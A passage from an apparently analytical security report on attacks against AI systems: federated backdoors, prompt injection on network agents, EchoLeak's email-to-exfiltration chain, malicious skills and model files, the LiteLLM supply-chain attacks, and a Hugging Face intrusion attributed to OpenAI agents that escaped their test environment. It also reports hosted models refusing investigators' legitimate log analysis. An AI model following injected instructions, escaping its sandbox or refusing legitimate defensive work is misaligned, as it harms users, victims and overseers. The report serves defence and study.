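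Least privilege would not help against measurements that were already false when they arrived. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), a rogue cell sent false performance figures to the xApp that assigns phones to cells. In a simulated network connected to real controller software, the cell received 248.5% more users than it should have. The researchers also built a detector that classified cells' reports with 99.2% accuracy. Accuracy combines false alarms and missed attacks, so this figure does not show whether most alarms on a real network would be false.

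### Detectors that several organisations train together

Federated learning lets organisations train an intrusion detector together without sharing their private traffic. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated weights, or the changes to them, to a server that combines everyone's updates. A dishonest participant can plant a backdoor by training its copy to classify malicious traffic as normal when a trigger is present, and the server never sees the poisoned examples.

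In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested defences on three datasets. Their method, RepGuard, compares how the participants' models represent traffic internally. When the trigger changed the traffic only slightly, RepGuard reduced the attack success rate to 10%. With strong triggers, the rate stayed at about 95% whichever defence they used.

Differences between honest participants make the problem harder, because a factory's traffic may look nothing like a bank's. In a test with very uneven data, the attack succeeded 48% of the time against RepGuard and 86% against FLTrust, an established defence. Tusar and Sazid also added noise during training to protect participants' privacy. The noise reduced accuracy only slightly but did not stop the backdoor.

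### Agents that manage networks

Operators are also starting to use language-model agents to diagnose faults and change settings. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) supports this but warns that the agents read text from system logs, suppliers' software and users' devices, any of which could contain a prompt injection.

An outsider can sometimes write to a log just by sending a request to a server that records it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Pasquini and colleagues manipulated IT-operations agents by planting misleading telemetry, succeeding in 90% of attempts on average. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, but the attack also got past three injection detectors. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that uses the known structure of telemetry to clean it before the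 agent reads it. The defence blocked this kind of attack without harming normal performance.

Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, compared several defences for network agents. They hid instructions in tickets, alerts and logs, some of which falsely claimed that a manager had approved a change to the network. Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each faced 80 attacks:

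| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
| Repeated safety reminders | 21.7% |
| Marking outside text | 18.3% |
| A second check by a model that does not see the outside text | 10.0% |
| Blocking the tool that changes settings | 5.0% |
| Checking the official approval record | 0% |

Blocking the tool also blocked every legitimate change in the test. The check against the approval record allowed all of them, because it compared the proposed action with the approved tool, device, change and time. There were no failures in 240 attacks, so the true failure rate on similar attacks is probably below 1.6%.

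The attack texts were fixed, so the prompt-based defences would probably do worse against an attacker who adapts, as such defences did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Rewording an attack would not get it past the approval check, but an attacker who could alter the approval records would defeat the check. The test also covered only the agent's first action, so it did not measure whether several permitted actions could together harm the network.

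## Weaknesses found in AI products and services in use

Most of the experiments described so far used systems that researchers had set up themselves. Researchers have also found flaws in products that companies and the public were already using.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the repair

Microsoft 365 Copilot works much like the mail assistant in the earlier example, answering employees' questions from their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a stranger could steal some of this data by sending an employee a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack:

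1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. The retrieval software adds the email to the model's input, along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions. It writes sensitive details into a web address and includes an image with that address in its answer.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image. The request carries the address, and therefore the data, to the attacker's server.

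Microsoft had three barriers that should have stopped this. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but the email passed because its wording resembled an ordinary business request to the employee. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text.

With that gap alone, the attack would have worked only if the employee clicked a link. An image loads without a click, but the third barrier allowed images only from approved domains. One approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any web address passed to it. The request therefore went to Microsoft's server, which forwarded it to the attacker. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

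Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. The flaw became public in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. This blocks the route by which the data left, but the model can still treat an email as an instruction, so an attacker who found another way to extract data could try again.

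*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, in which a phishing email made it search the inbox and hide what it found in a link that the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that similar attacks had appeared in a dozen products. He attributes them to the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out, all of which most useful workplace assistants have.

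OpenAI's Deep Research is an agent that searches the web and can read a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which invisible text in an email instructed the agent to find private data and visit a web address containing that data. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the victim's employer might have had no record of it on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it.

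Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores estimate how much damage a flaw could do, not how often anyone has used it. The only known thefts of data through EchoLeak were in researchers' own tests, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" attack of its kind.

### Flaws in coding and browser agents

EchoLeak depended on the model following an outsider's instructions, but several flaws disclosed since then were in the software around the model. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes two in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one, a setting hidden in a project's files ran an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project, before the developer had seen the file. The other let an attacker redirect the developer's session through another server and collect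 access keys. An attacker could deliver either exploit through a shared code project.

Both flaws now have patches. Training the model to resist injections would not have helped with the first, because the program ran the command without any input from the model. Check Point Research warns that other coding agents also load project files automatically. Google patched a maximum-severity flaw in its own command-line agent, Gemini CLI, around the same time.

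Claude Code's settings files have also leaked secrets without any attack. These files store commands the developer has approved, some of which contain passwords or keys. Check Point Research examined about 46,500 published software packages and found that 428 included a settings file by accident. Roughly 33 of those contained working credentials.

In July 2026, Manifold Security reported a different problem in Claude for Chrome, which lets Anthropic's model work inside a browser. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude for Chrome waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks. It did not check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The attacker would first have to get a malicious extension into the browser. Manifold considers the flaw critical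 if the user has also allowed Claude to act without asking.

Agents can also install the wrong software. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) examines cases where an agent invents a plausible name for an add-on it is looking for. An attacker who predicts that name can register it and wait for agents to download the package. ClawHub, the main public registry of add-ons for the OpenClaw agent, replied in May 2026 that it accepted the risk but that registering a name was not enough for an attack to succeed, because its security checks block malicious packages. ClawHub was considering reserving the most likely names and making agents verify an add-on before installing it. Its defense depends heavily on the security checks, and the scanners that examine its add-ons often disagree with one another.

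### Serving programs and open servers

Many people run open models on their own machines with a program called Ollama. In May 2026, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) disclosed that an outsider could read an Ollama server's memory with three requests and no password. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to an out-of-bounds read, where the code that loads model files reads past the end of the data it was given and into neighbouring memory. That memory can contain other users' prompts and secret keys. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

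Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. Check Point Research overstates this estimate when it writes that the Ollama flaw left roughly 300,000 servers "leaking" data, because a reachable server leaks only if it runs an old version and somebody attacks it.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* gives the best count of open servers, from a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the project found Ollama on about 175,000 hosts in 130 countries. A persistent core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity, so the number in regular use may be far lower than the total. Nearly half of the hosts could call tools, for example to run code or contact other services. An intruder could do more with these hosts than read prompts or use the owner's computing power.

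These servers are open because of how their owners configured them. TechInformed explains that Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until someone changes a setting. Updating Ollama would fix the memory leak, but a server without a login would still accept requests from anyone who can reach it. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends keeping Ollama local or putting remote access behind a login or a private network.

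That study also shows why scans can overcount. An open port that Ollama normally uses may belong to another program, so the researchers counted a server only if they got a recognisable reply and found evidence of a model. They confirmed just one server, but they were scanning mainly routers and gateways, where few people would run a language model.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run a program as soon as someone opens them. Python's common pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to almost any function on the computer. An attacker can publish a file that looks like a model but opens a connection to the attacker's server. The attack doesn't require a trigger or poisoned training. Formats such as SafeTensors prevent this by storing only the weights.

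Most scanners search the file for suspicious functions without running it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a scanner that instead opens each model in a separate process, runs it and records its requests to the operating system. The scanner checked 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models among the 105,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600, and none on the other two platforms.

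Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so the others may include tests and demonstrations. One of the two was presented as a language model of about 300 megabytes, but its main file was only 10 kilobytes. It gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer and was downloaded 108 times in three days without any of the platform's scanners flagging it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out. In a further scan that ran until August, they checked 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, including two real-world samples.

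The true number of malicious models is probably higher. To check for missed cases, Ali and Case ran several ordinary scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, but manual inspection confirmed only eight as malicious, so nearly 99% were false alarms. Their own scanner had caught five of the eight. If it missed the same share across all 105,000 Hugging Face models, about 66 of them would have been malicious, although eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Their scanner would also miss code that waits for a certain date or input, which is how a careful attacker might hide it.

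Even a few malicious files can reach many people. Check Point Research cites a fake "OpenAI privacy filter" on Hugging Face that was downloaded 244,000 times before researchers noticed that it installed malware. The download count may overstate the number of victims, since automated programs also download models.

### Malicious add-ons for agents

Skills are add-ons that give an agent written instructions for a task, often with programs included. In early 2026, publishing one on ClawHub required only a short text file and an account more than a week old. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), attackers in a campaign called ClawHavoc gave malicious skills names resembling popular ones and inflated their download counts. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for AI services.

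Counts of malicious skills differ widely:

| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, disclosed February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 (12%) |
| Later update | more than 10,700 | at least 824 (about 8%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 (2%) |
| Zhao and colleagues, April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 (1%) |

The falling percentages do not show that the registry became safer, because the researchers used different methods and the registry was growing quickly. Some of the numbers are also hard to trace. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) attributes the figure of 824 to Koi Security, but *ASTELD* (2026) attributes it to Bitdefender. The security company Antiy counted at least 1,184 by 5 February, all from 12 accounts. Check Point Research attributes 44 skills to ClawHavoc, with over 12,500 downloads.

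*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which also reports 76 confirmed cases, counts a skill again each time someone republishes it. The paper notes that its reviewers did not have time to check every suspicious skill, so 76 is not a complete count.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful count for estimating how common malicious skills were, because it covers a large snapshot of the registry and people reviewed the results. An automated scanner flagged 2,473 skills. The researchers ran these in isolation, examined the evidence by hand, and confirmed that about a quarter were malicious. In a benchmark where half the skills were malicious, about 80% of those the scanner flagged were malicious. It did worse on the registry partly because malicious skills were much rarer there.

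Two publishers accounted for 88% of the confirmed cases. When Zhao and colleagues rechecked the registry in July, all the malicious skills from those two were gone, and only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable. Removing a few accounts can therefore clear most known malicious skills, but it does not remove copies that users have already installed.

ClawHub cannot rely on a single scanner. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. Users add little scrutiny, since 78% of skills had no stars or comments.

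### Hidden instructions on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for prompt injections at 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases and then checked the matches, because many came from tutorials and news articles about injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

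A targeted search of two other databases brought the total to 15,387. Reviewers sorted these by purpose, and one injection could have several:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI, for example by making it return random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material.
- 3,096 tried to reveal whether a visitor was an AI.
- 1,521 promoted a product, person or source.
- 13 tried to steal data.

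Some of the disruptive injections had dangerous aims, including 157 that told the AI to run commands such as deleting a database. These and the 13 attempts at theft make up about 1% of the total. Most of the rest came from website owners who wanted to annoy, block or influence AI systems. About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, so hiding the text is weak evidence of criminal intent.

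Few of the injections worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. When the models received only a page's plain text, they followed the injection 3.9% of the time overall, and small models followed it 8% of the time. The rates were lower when the input included the page's code, partly because some of these inputs were too long for a model to process. Nobody had optimised these injections against a particular model, whereas the attackers in the experiments above had optimised theirs.

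Google reached a similar conclusion from its own search of Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for known phrases, had a Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated, and one was clearly a website owner's experiment.

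Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would be 32%, as would a rise from 2,500 to 3,300, so the figure is evidence of growing interest but not of a large threat.

Check Point Research cites a count of roughly 15,300 injections, which comes from Khodayari and colleagues and is not independent evidence. It also cites other research that verified 10 cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing keys. In its own monitoring, detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of everything it observed. But these detections are not confirmed attacks, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless text would produce a similar rate with no attacks. Agents were also processing more long documents, which may have caused more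 false alarms.

All these searches could miss important cases. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages that require a login, and a website can show an injection only to visitors it identifies as AI agents. Searching for known phrases is also more likely to find crude attacks. The injection in EchoLeak read like office correspondence, so a similar one on a web page would probably not have contained those phrases.

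Companies have also used hidden instructions for marketing. According to Check Point Research, Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking a link added an instruction to the assistant's memory to trust the company as a source. The companies used the same method as attackers, but to influence recommendations rather than to break into systems.

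### What is known about actual use

Many of these figures come from security companies, which benefit when customers see AI as dangerous. Their research can still be sound, but their headline numbers often include much more than attacks. Snyk, for example, found at least one security issue in 1,467 skills but confirmed malicious code in only 76. Check Point Research reports weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 MCP servers, which shows that much of this software needs repair but not that anyone has attacked it.

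Check Point Research cites about 91,000 sessions in one quarter in which attackers probed language-model servers. This shows that attackers are looking for such servers, but one automated scanner can produce thousands of sessions, and most of those sessions may have achieved nothing.

Evidence that attackers have used the flaws in assistants is especially scarce. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers through EchoLeak. It runs Copilot's servers, so it was better placed than its customers to look for one. But a successful attack would have looked like an ordinary question followed by a broken image, and how much Microsoft could rule out depends on what it logged.

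The evidence that attackers use conventional flaws is firmer. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, among those that attackers have exploited. In a campaign called ShadowRay 2.0, intruders took over unprotected clusters running Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines, and used them to mine cryptocurrency. An owner may notice the computing power lost to mining, but would have much less reason to investigate if an intruder only copied prompts from an open Ollama server.

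## Investigated break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers

Investigated break-ins are the best evidence of what attackers do in practice, but the only detailed account often comes from the victim. Two of the best-documented cases from 2026 involved LiteLLM, a free program that lets software send requests to AI models from many suppliers. The company with the mail assistant might use it to switch between models without rewriting its own software. Machines that run LiteLLM therefore often hold keys to several AI services, as well as ordinary passwords.

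### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the first attack to Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. In late February 2026, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's code repository and stole a powerful access token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so an intruder whose old credential still worked may have been able to read the new ones.

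About three weeks later, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the access that had survived. The attack then reached LiteLLM in four steps:

1. On 19 March, TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool, so projects that asked for a version they already trusted received malicious code.
2. LiteLLM's build system, which tests and packages new releases, installed Trivy without specifying a version. It received a malicious copy and ran it as a security scan.
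3. The malicious copy read LiteLLM's publishing credentials and sent them to the attackers.
4. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses in their build system. The system did not pin the Trivy scanner to a specific version, it ran every step in one shared environment, and it kept long-lived publishing passwords there. A scanner does not need publishing passwords, so separating the steps would have stopped the attack before it reached them.

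Accounts differ on the fourth step. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes that the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded the malicious versions directly, while SOCRadar writes at one point that the build system published them. LiteLLM's explanation is better supported, because neither version had a matching release in its code repository.

TeamPCP was attacking other projects at the same time, using keys stolen in each attack to carry out the next. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes a worm that used stolen keys to republish dozens of JavaScript packages with malicious code, followed by an attack on another security company, Checkmarx. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the group compromised Telnyx, a package for telephone services.

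### What the malicious versions did

The attackers released the two versions 13 minutes apart. The first ran its malicious code only when an application loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. The second added a file that Python processes at every startup, so the code ran on any machine where the package was installed, even if nothing used LiteLLM.

Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords, login keys and keys to AI services. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. They also installed a program that could fetch further instructions. On machines managed by Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of computers, they tried to install that program on every computer in the group.

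The malware was hard to spot mainly because it came in a package with the right name, from the usual source. SOCRadar reports that the malware also made its outgoing traffic look like ordinary monitoring data. If it could not send the stolen files out, it could create a public repository in the victim's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and leave them there for the attackers to collect.

Many victims would not have known they used LiteLLM, because it is often installed as part of other software. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on it directly, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with fixed versions of all its parts, did not allow them.

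### How a bug exposed the attack

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, discovered the attack when an engineer's computer crashed. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), LiteLLM had been installed along with a tool connector in the engineer's code editor. The malicious startup file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of resources. The engineer used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to help find the cause.

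The attackers made this mistake while trying to reach more machines. Their first version had no startup file, so it did not have the bug and might have gone unnoticed for much longer. When people began a discussion of the attack on LiteLLM's public page, hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with spam. The owner's account, which the attackers had probably taken over, then closed the discussion.

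### How many organisations lost data

The published figures for this attack range from 40 minutes to more than two and a half hours, and from 1,000 organisations to more than 2,500. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each source counted:

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | time the malicious versions were available |
| FutureSearch | 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes | downloads of both versions |
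| PyPI | over 119,000 downloads in 2 hours 32 minutes | downloads of the malicious versions |
| CloudSEK | over 2,500 organisations, 434,000 build pipelines | possible exposure, reconstructed from captured files |
| Australian police | over 1,000 organisations | TeamPCP's whole campaign |

The longer period, 152 minutes, is probably correct. PyPI blocked the files itself, and its *Incident Report* (2026) dates the first user's report to 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is later than LiteLLM and FutureSearch say the block took effect. The download rate also supports the longer period. PyPI normally records about 1,700 installations of LiteLLM a minute across all versions. Over 40 minutes, the 119,000 downloads would average nearly 3,000 a minute, well above that rate. Over 152 minutes, they average about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50%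 of installations automatically take the newest version.

FutureSearch's total does not conflict with PyPI's because FutureSearch counted downloads over a shorter period, at about 1,000 a minute. Neither total is the number of victims, since an automated build system may download the same package many times a day. Also, 31% of the downloads FutureSearch counted were of the first version, which did nothing unless an application loaded the gateway.

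The security company CloudSEK derived the figure of 2,500 organisations from files that the malware captured. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* quotes CloudSEK's warning that the figure does not prove a successful attack on every organisation listed. SOCRadar describes the 434,000 items as files captured from build systems, so the number is not a count of separate pipelines.

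Most of these organisations were probably exposed through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that 2,085, or 95%, first appeared before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The earliest dates from 18 minutes after TeamPCP built its malicious version of Trivy. The other 103 organisations first appeared on 24 March. The number of LiteLLM victims could be lower or higher than 103, because some of these organisations may have been running the malicious Trivy, and LiteLLM may have exposed some of the 2,085 a second time.

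The police estimate covers the whole campaign and includes more than 500,000 stolen credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. SOCRadar saw a collection of similar size, about 340 gigabytes before compression, for sale on the messaging service Telegram, and it may well be the same data. Nobody has established how many organisations lost data through LiteLLM alone.

### Mercor, other victims and the arrests

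The best-known victim is Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers. About a week after the attack, Mercor told TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. A group using the name Lapsus$ said it had taken several terabytes of Mercor's data and offered them for sale. Wired reported that Meta, one of Mercor's customers, paused its work with the company.

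Mercor confirmed that the attack reached it, but the size of the theft is the sellers' own claim. A data supplier's files can reveal what its customers are training their models to do, so an attacker may learn an AI developer's methods without entering the developer's network.

Criminals also appear to have used credentials from other stages of the campaign. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, linked the Trivy attack to the theft of about 92 gigabytes from a European Commission cloud account. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP.

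On 26 August 2026, Australian police charged two men from the Perth area, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police consider both "principal participants" in the group. The courts have not yet tested the allegations. *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (ramimac.me, 2026), a transcript of the press conference, records that police seized 100 terabytes of data at one address and did not rule out further arrests.

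The arrests may not end the campaign. The FBI called one of the men the alleged leader, but the Australian commander described both only as members. In *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, Krebs (2026) quotes a Google analyst who regards TeamPCP as a loose community of skilled individuals rather than a gang with a single operator. Someone also published the code of the group's worm in May, and anyone who copied it can still use it. After the code was published, TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever used it in the largest attack.

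### The second attack on LiteLLM

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build system, locked its tools to specific versions and began signing its Docker images. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces stored passwords with credentials that expire quickly and work only from an approved build process. FutureSearch had argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack, and it would at least have blocked a direct upload with a stolen password.

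On 21 October 2026, another malicious version of LiteLLM appeared. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that this time its own build system "built, signed and published" the release. The signature was genuine because the attackers had taken control of the process that the new safeguards relied on.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. The key opened an internal tool for running AI agents. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) explains that LiteLLM noticed the mistake and removed the file containing the key, but did not cancel the key itself. In October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a token that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories.

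The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The cloud-security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the victims' accounts could use. Removing the package quickly did little to protect anyone whose credentials had already been stolen. They had to cancel them within hours, before many of them would have heard about the attack.

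PyPI recommends setting the installer to ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day delay would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception. If everyone waited, there would be fewer early victims to notice something wrong, so discovery would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages for PyPI.

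### A malicious dataset at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, also hosts datasets, and its servers run programs that process them. In July 2026, intruders used those programs to get into the company's internal network. Hugging Face describes the intrusion as follows:

1. The intruders supplied a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws. One was in a dataset loader that could run code from a remote source. The other was a template injection, in which software that fills in the blanks of a configuration file runs an attacker's text as a command.
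2. Either flaw could run code on a server that processed datasets. From there, the intruders gained control of the underlying machine.
3. They collected credentials for the company's cloud services and groups of servers.
4. Over a weekend, they used these credentials for lateral movement, the progress from one machine to others, and entered several internal groups of servers.

The intruders worked from many short-lived environments. They sent their commands through public internet services and kept switching services, so blocking a single address would have achieved little. They also left decoy activity, which investigators had to separate from actions that had a real effect.

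OpenAI later said that the intruders were its own AI agents, which had escaped their test environment. Hugging Face could not tell this from its own records. It had recognised that an autonomous system was responsible, but suspected either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model with no safeguards.

### How AI helped to find and analyse the intrusion

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to pick out the few security records that deserve attention. It connected several signals and raised the alarm. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response. The detection was a success for AI-assisted monitoring, but one case is not enough to tell how many intrusions such a system misses or how many false alarms it raises.

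Investigators then had to examine a log of the intruders' actions with more than 17,000 events. They first tried using leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and malicious code. The filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers. The model reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and helped separate decoys from real damage. The company estimates that this analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model on its own servers also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

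Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. This seems sensible because an investigator has little time to set up a large model during an attack. A provider could also give verified security teams access with fewer restrictions, but the victim would then have to send its logs, including any live credentials, to an outside company.

The intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. It found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models, datasets or applications on its site. When it published its account on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer or partner data.

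### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. According to Cathedral, the agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. The news site eSecurity Planet reported both companies' accounts that month.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and of breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied it had followed the standards of security research.

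The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. A company can keep its payroll and its model weights on separate systems, so an intruder may read one without reaching the other. The companies dispute how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral was entitled to go as far as it did. Both have an interest in the answer, since a serious intrusion helps Cathedral as a security start-up and a minor one helps Anthropic. The exposure of customer details is the best-supported claim, because Anthropic admitted it against its own interest.

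### Copying models through false accounts

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, lets a competitor copy the other model's abilities without breaking into anything. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 false accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each made up of a prompt and its answer, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

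Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers that controlled large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would be normal for a programmer who uses the model every day.

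Anthropic saw the pattern only when it looked at many accounts together. It linked the accounts through IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic is the only source for these numbers, and it used the report to support US restrictions on chip exports to China. The count of exchanges also does not measure how much the competitors gained. A distilled copy may be much worse than the original overall, but a company may only want to improve its own model at a few tasks, such as programming.

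### The cases compared

| Case | Entry point | Means of hiding | Time to detection | Method of detection | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Publishing credential stolen through Trivy | Genuine package name, traffic resembling monitoring data | 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report to PyPI | A bug in the malware crashed a computer | Mercor confirmed that it was affected; total unknown |
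| LiteLLM, October | Master key published in May and never cancelled | Genuine build and signature | Available for about two hours | Unclear | Cloud credentials, which the attacker tried within hours |
| Hugging Face, July | Malicious dataset and two code-execution flaws | Temporary environments, public services, decoys | Probably days | AI-assisted monitoring | Some internal datasets and service credentials |
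| Anthropic and Cathedral, October | Third-party business software | Unclear | Unclear; entry took less than 12 hours | Unclear | Some customers' contact and account details |
| Copying of Claude, reported in February | False accounts | Requests spread over many accounts and mixed with normal use | Varied; one campaign was still running | Links between accounts and patterns of use | Over 16 million exchanges, by Anthropic's count |

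The detection times are not directly comparable because they start from different events. The 1 hour 19 minutes for LiteLLM is counted from the upload to PyPI, but the attackers had stolen the publishing credential earlier, and the first theft from Trivy took place almost a month before the upload. The October attack was discovered about five months after the master key leaked.

### Which steps depended on AI

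Most of the steps in these break-ins would have worked against any software company. TeamPCP exploited a poorly protected build system, unpinned software versions and stored passwords. It used much the same method against Telnyx, which has nothing to do with language models. The stolen keys were also mostly ordinary. In SOCRadar's records, 157 organisations had exposed keys for OpenAI's services, 321 had exposed keys for Amazon's cloud, and 481 had exposed private encryption or login keys.

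AI still affected which systems were attacked and how far the attacks spread. LiteLLM was a valuable target because it sits between a company's applications and its AI services. Agent frameworks and tool connectors also installed it on machines whose owners had never chosen it. In the October attack, the internal tool for running agents held a token that gave control of every repository. This was a failure of least privilege, and such failures become more likely as companies give agents broad access to do useful work.

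The agents entered Hugging Face through a weakness typical of AI platforms, which process files from strangers and sometimes let those files run code. The malicious model files found on the same platform exploit a similar weakness. Once inside, the agents stole credentials and used them to reach other machines, as human intruders do. Automation let them take thousands of actions in a few days. The defenders faced a new problem when hosted models refused to read the logs.

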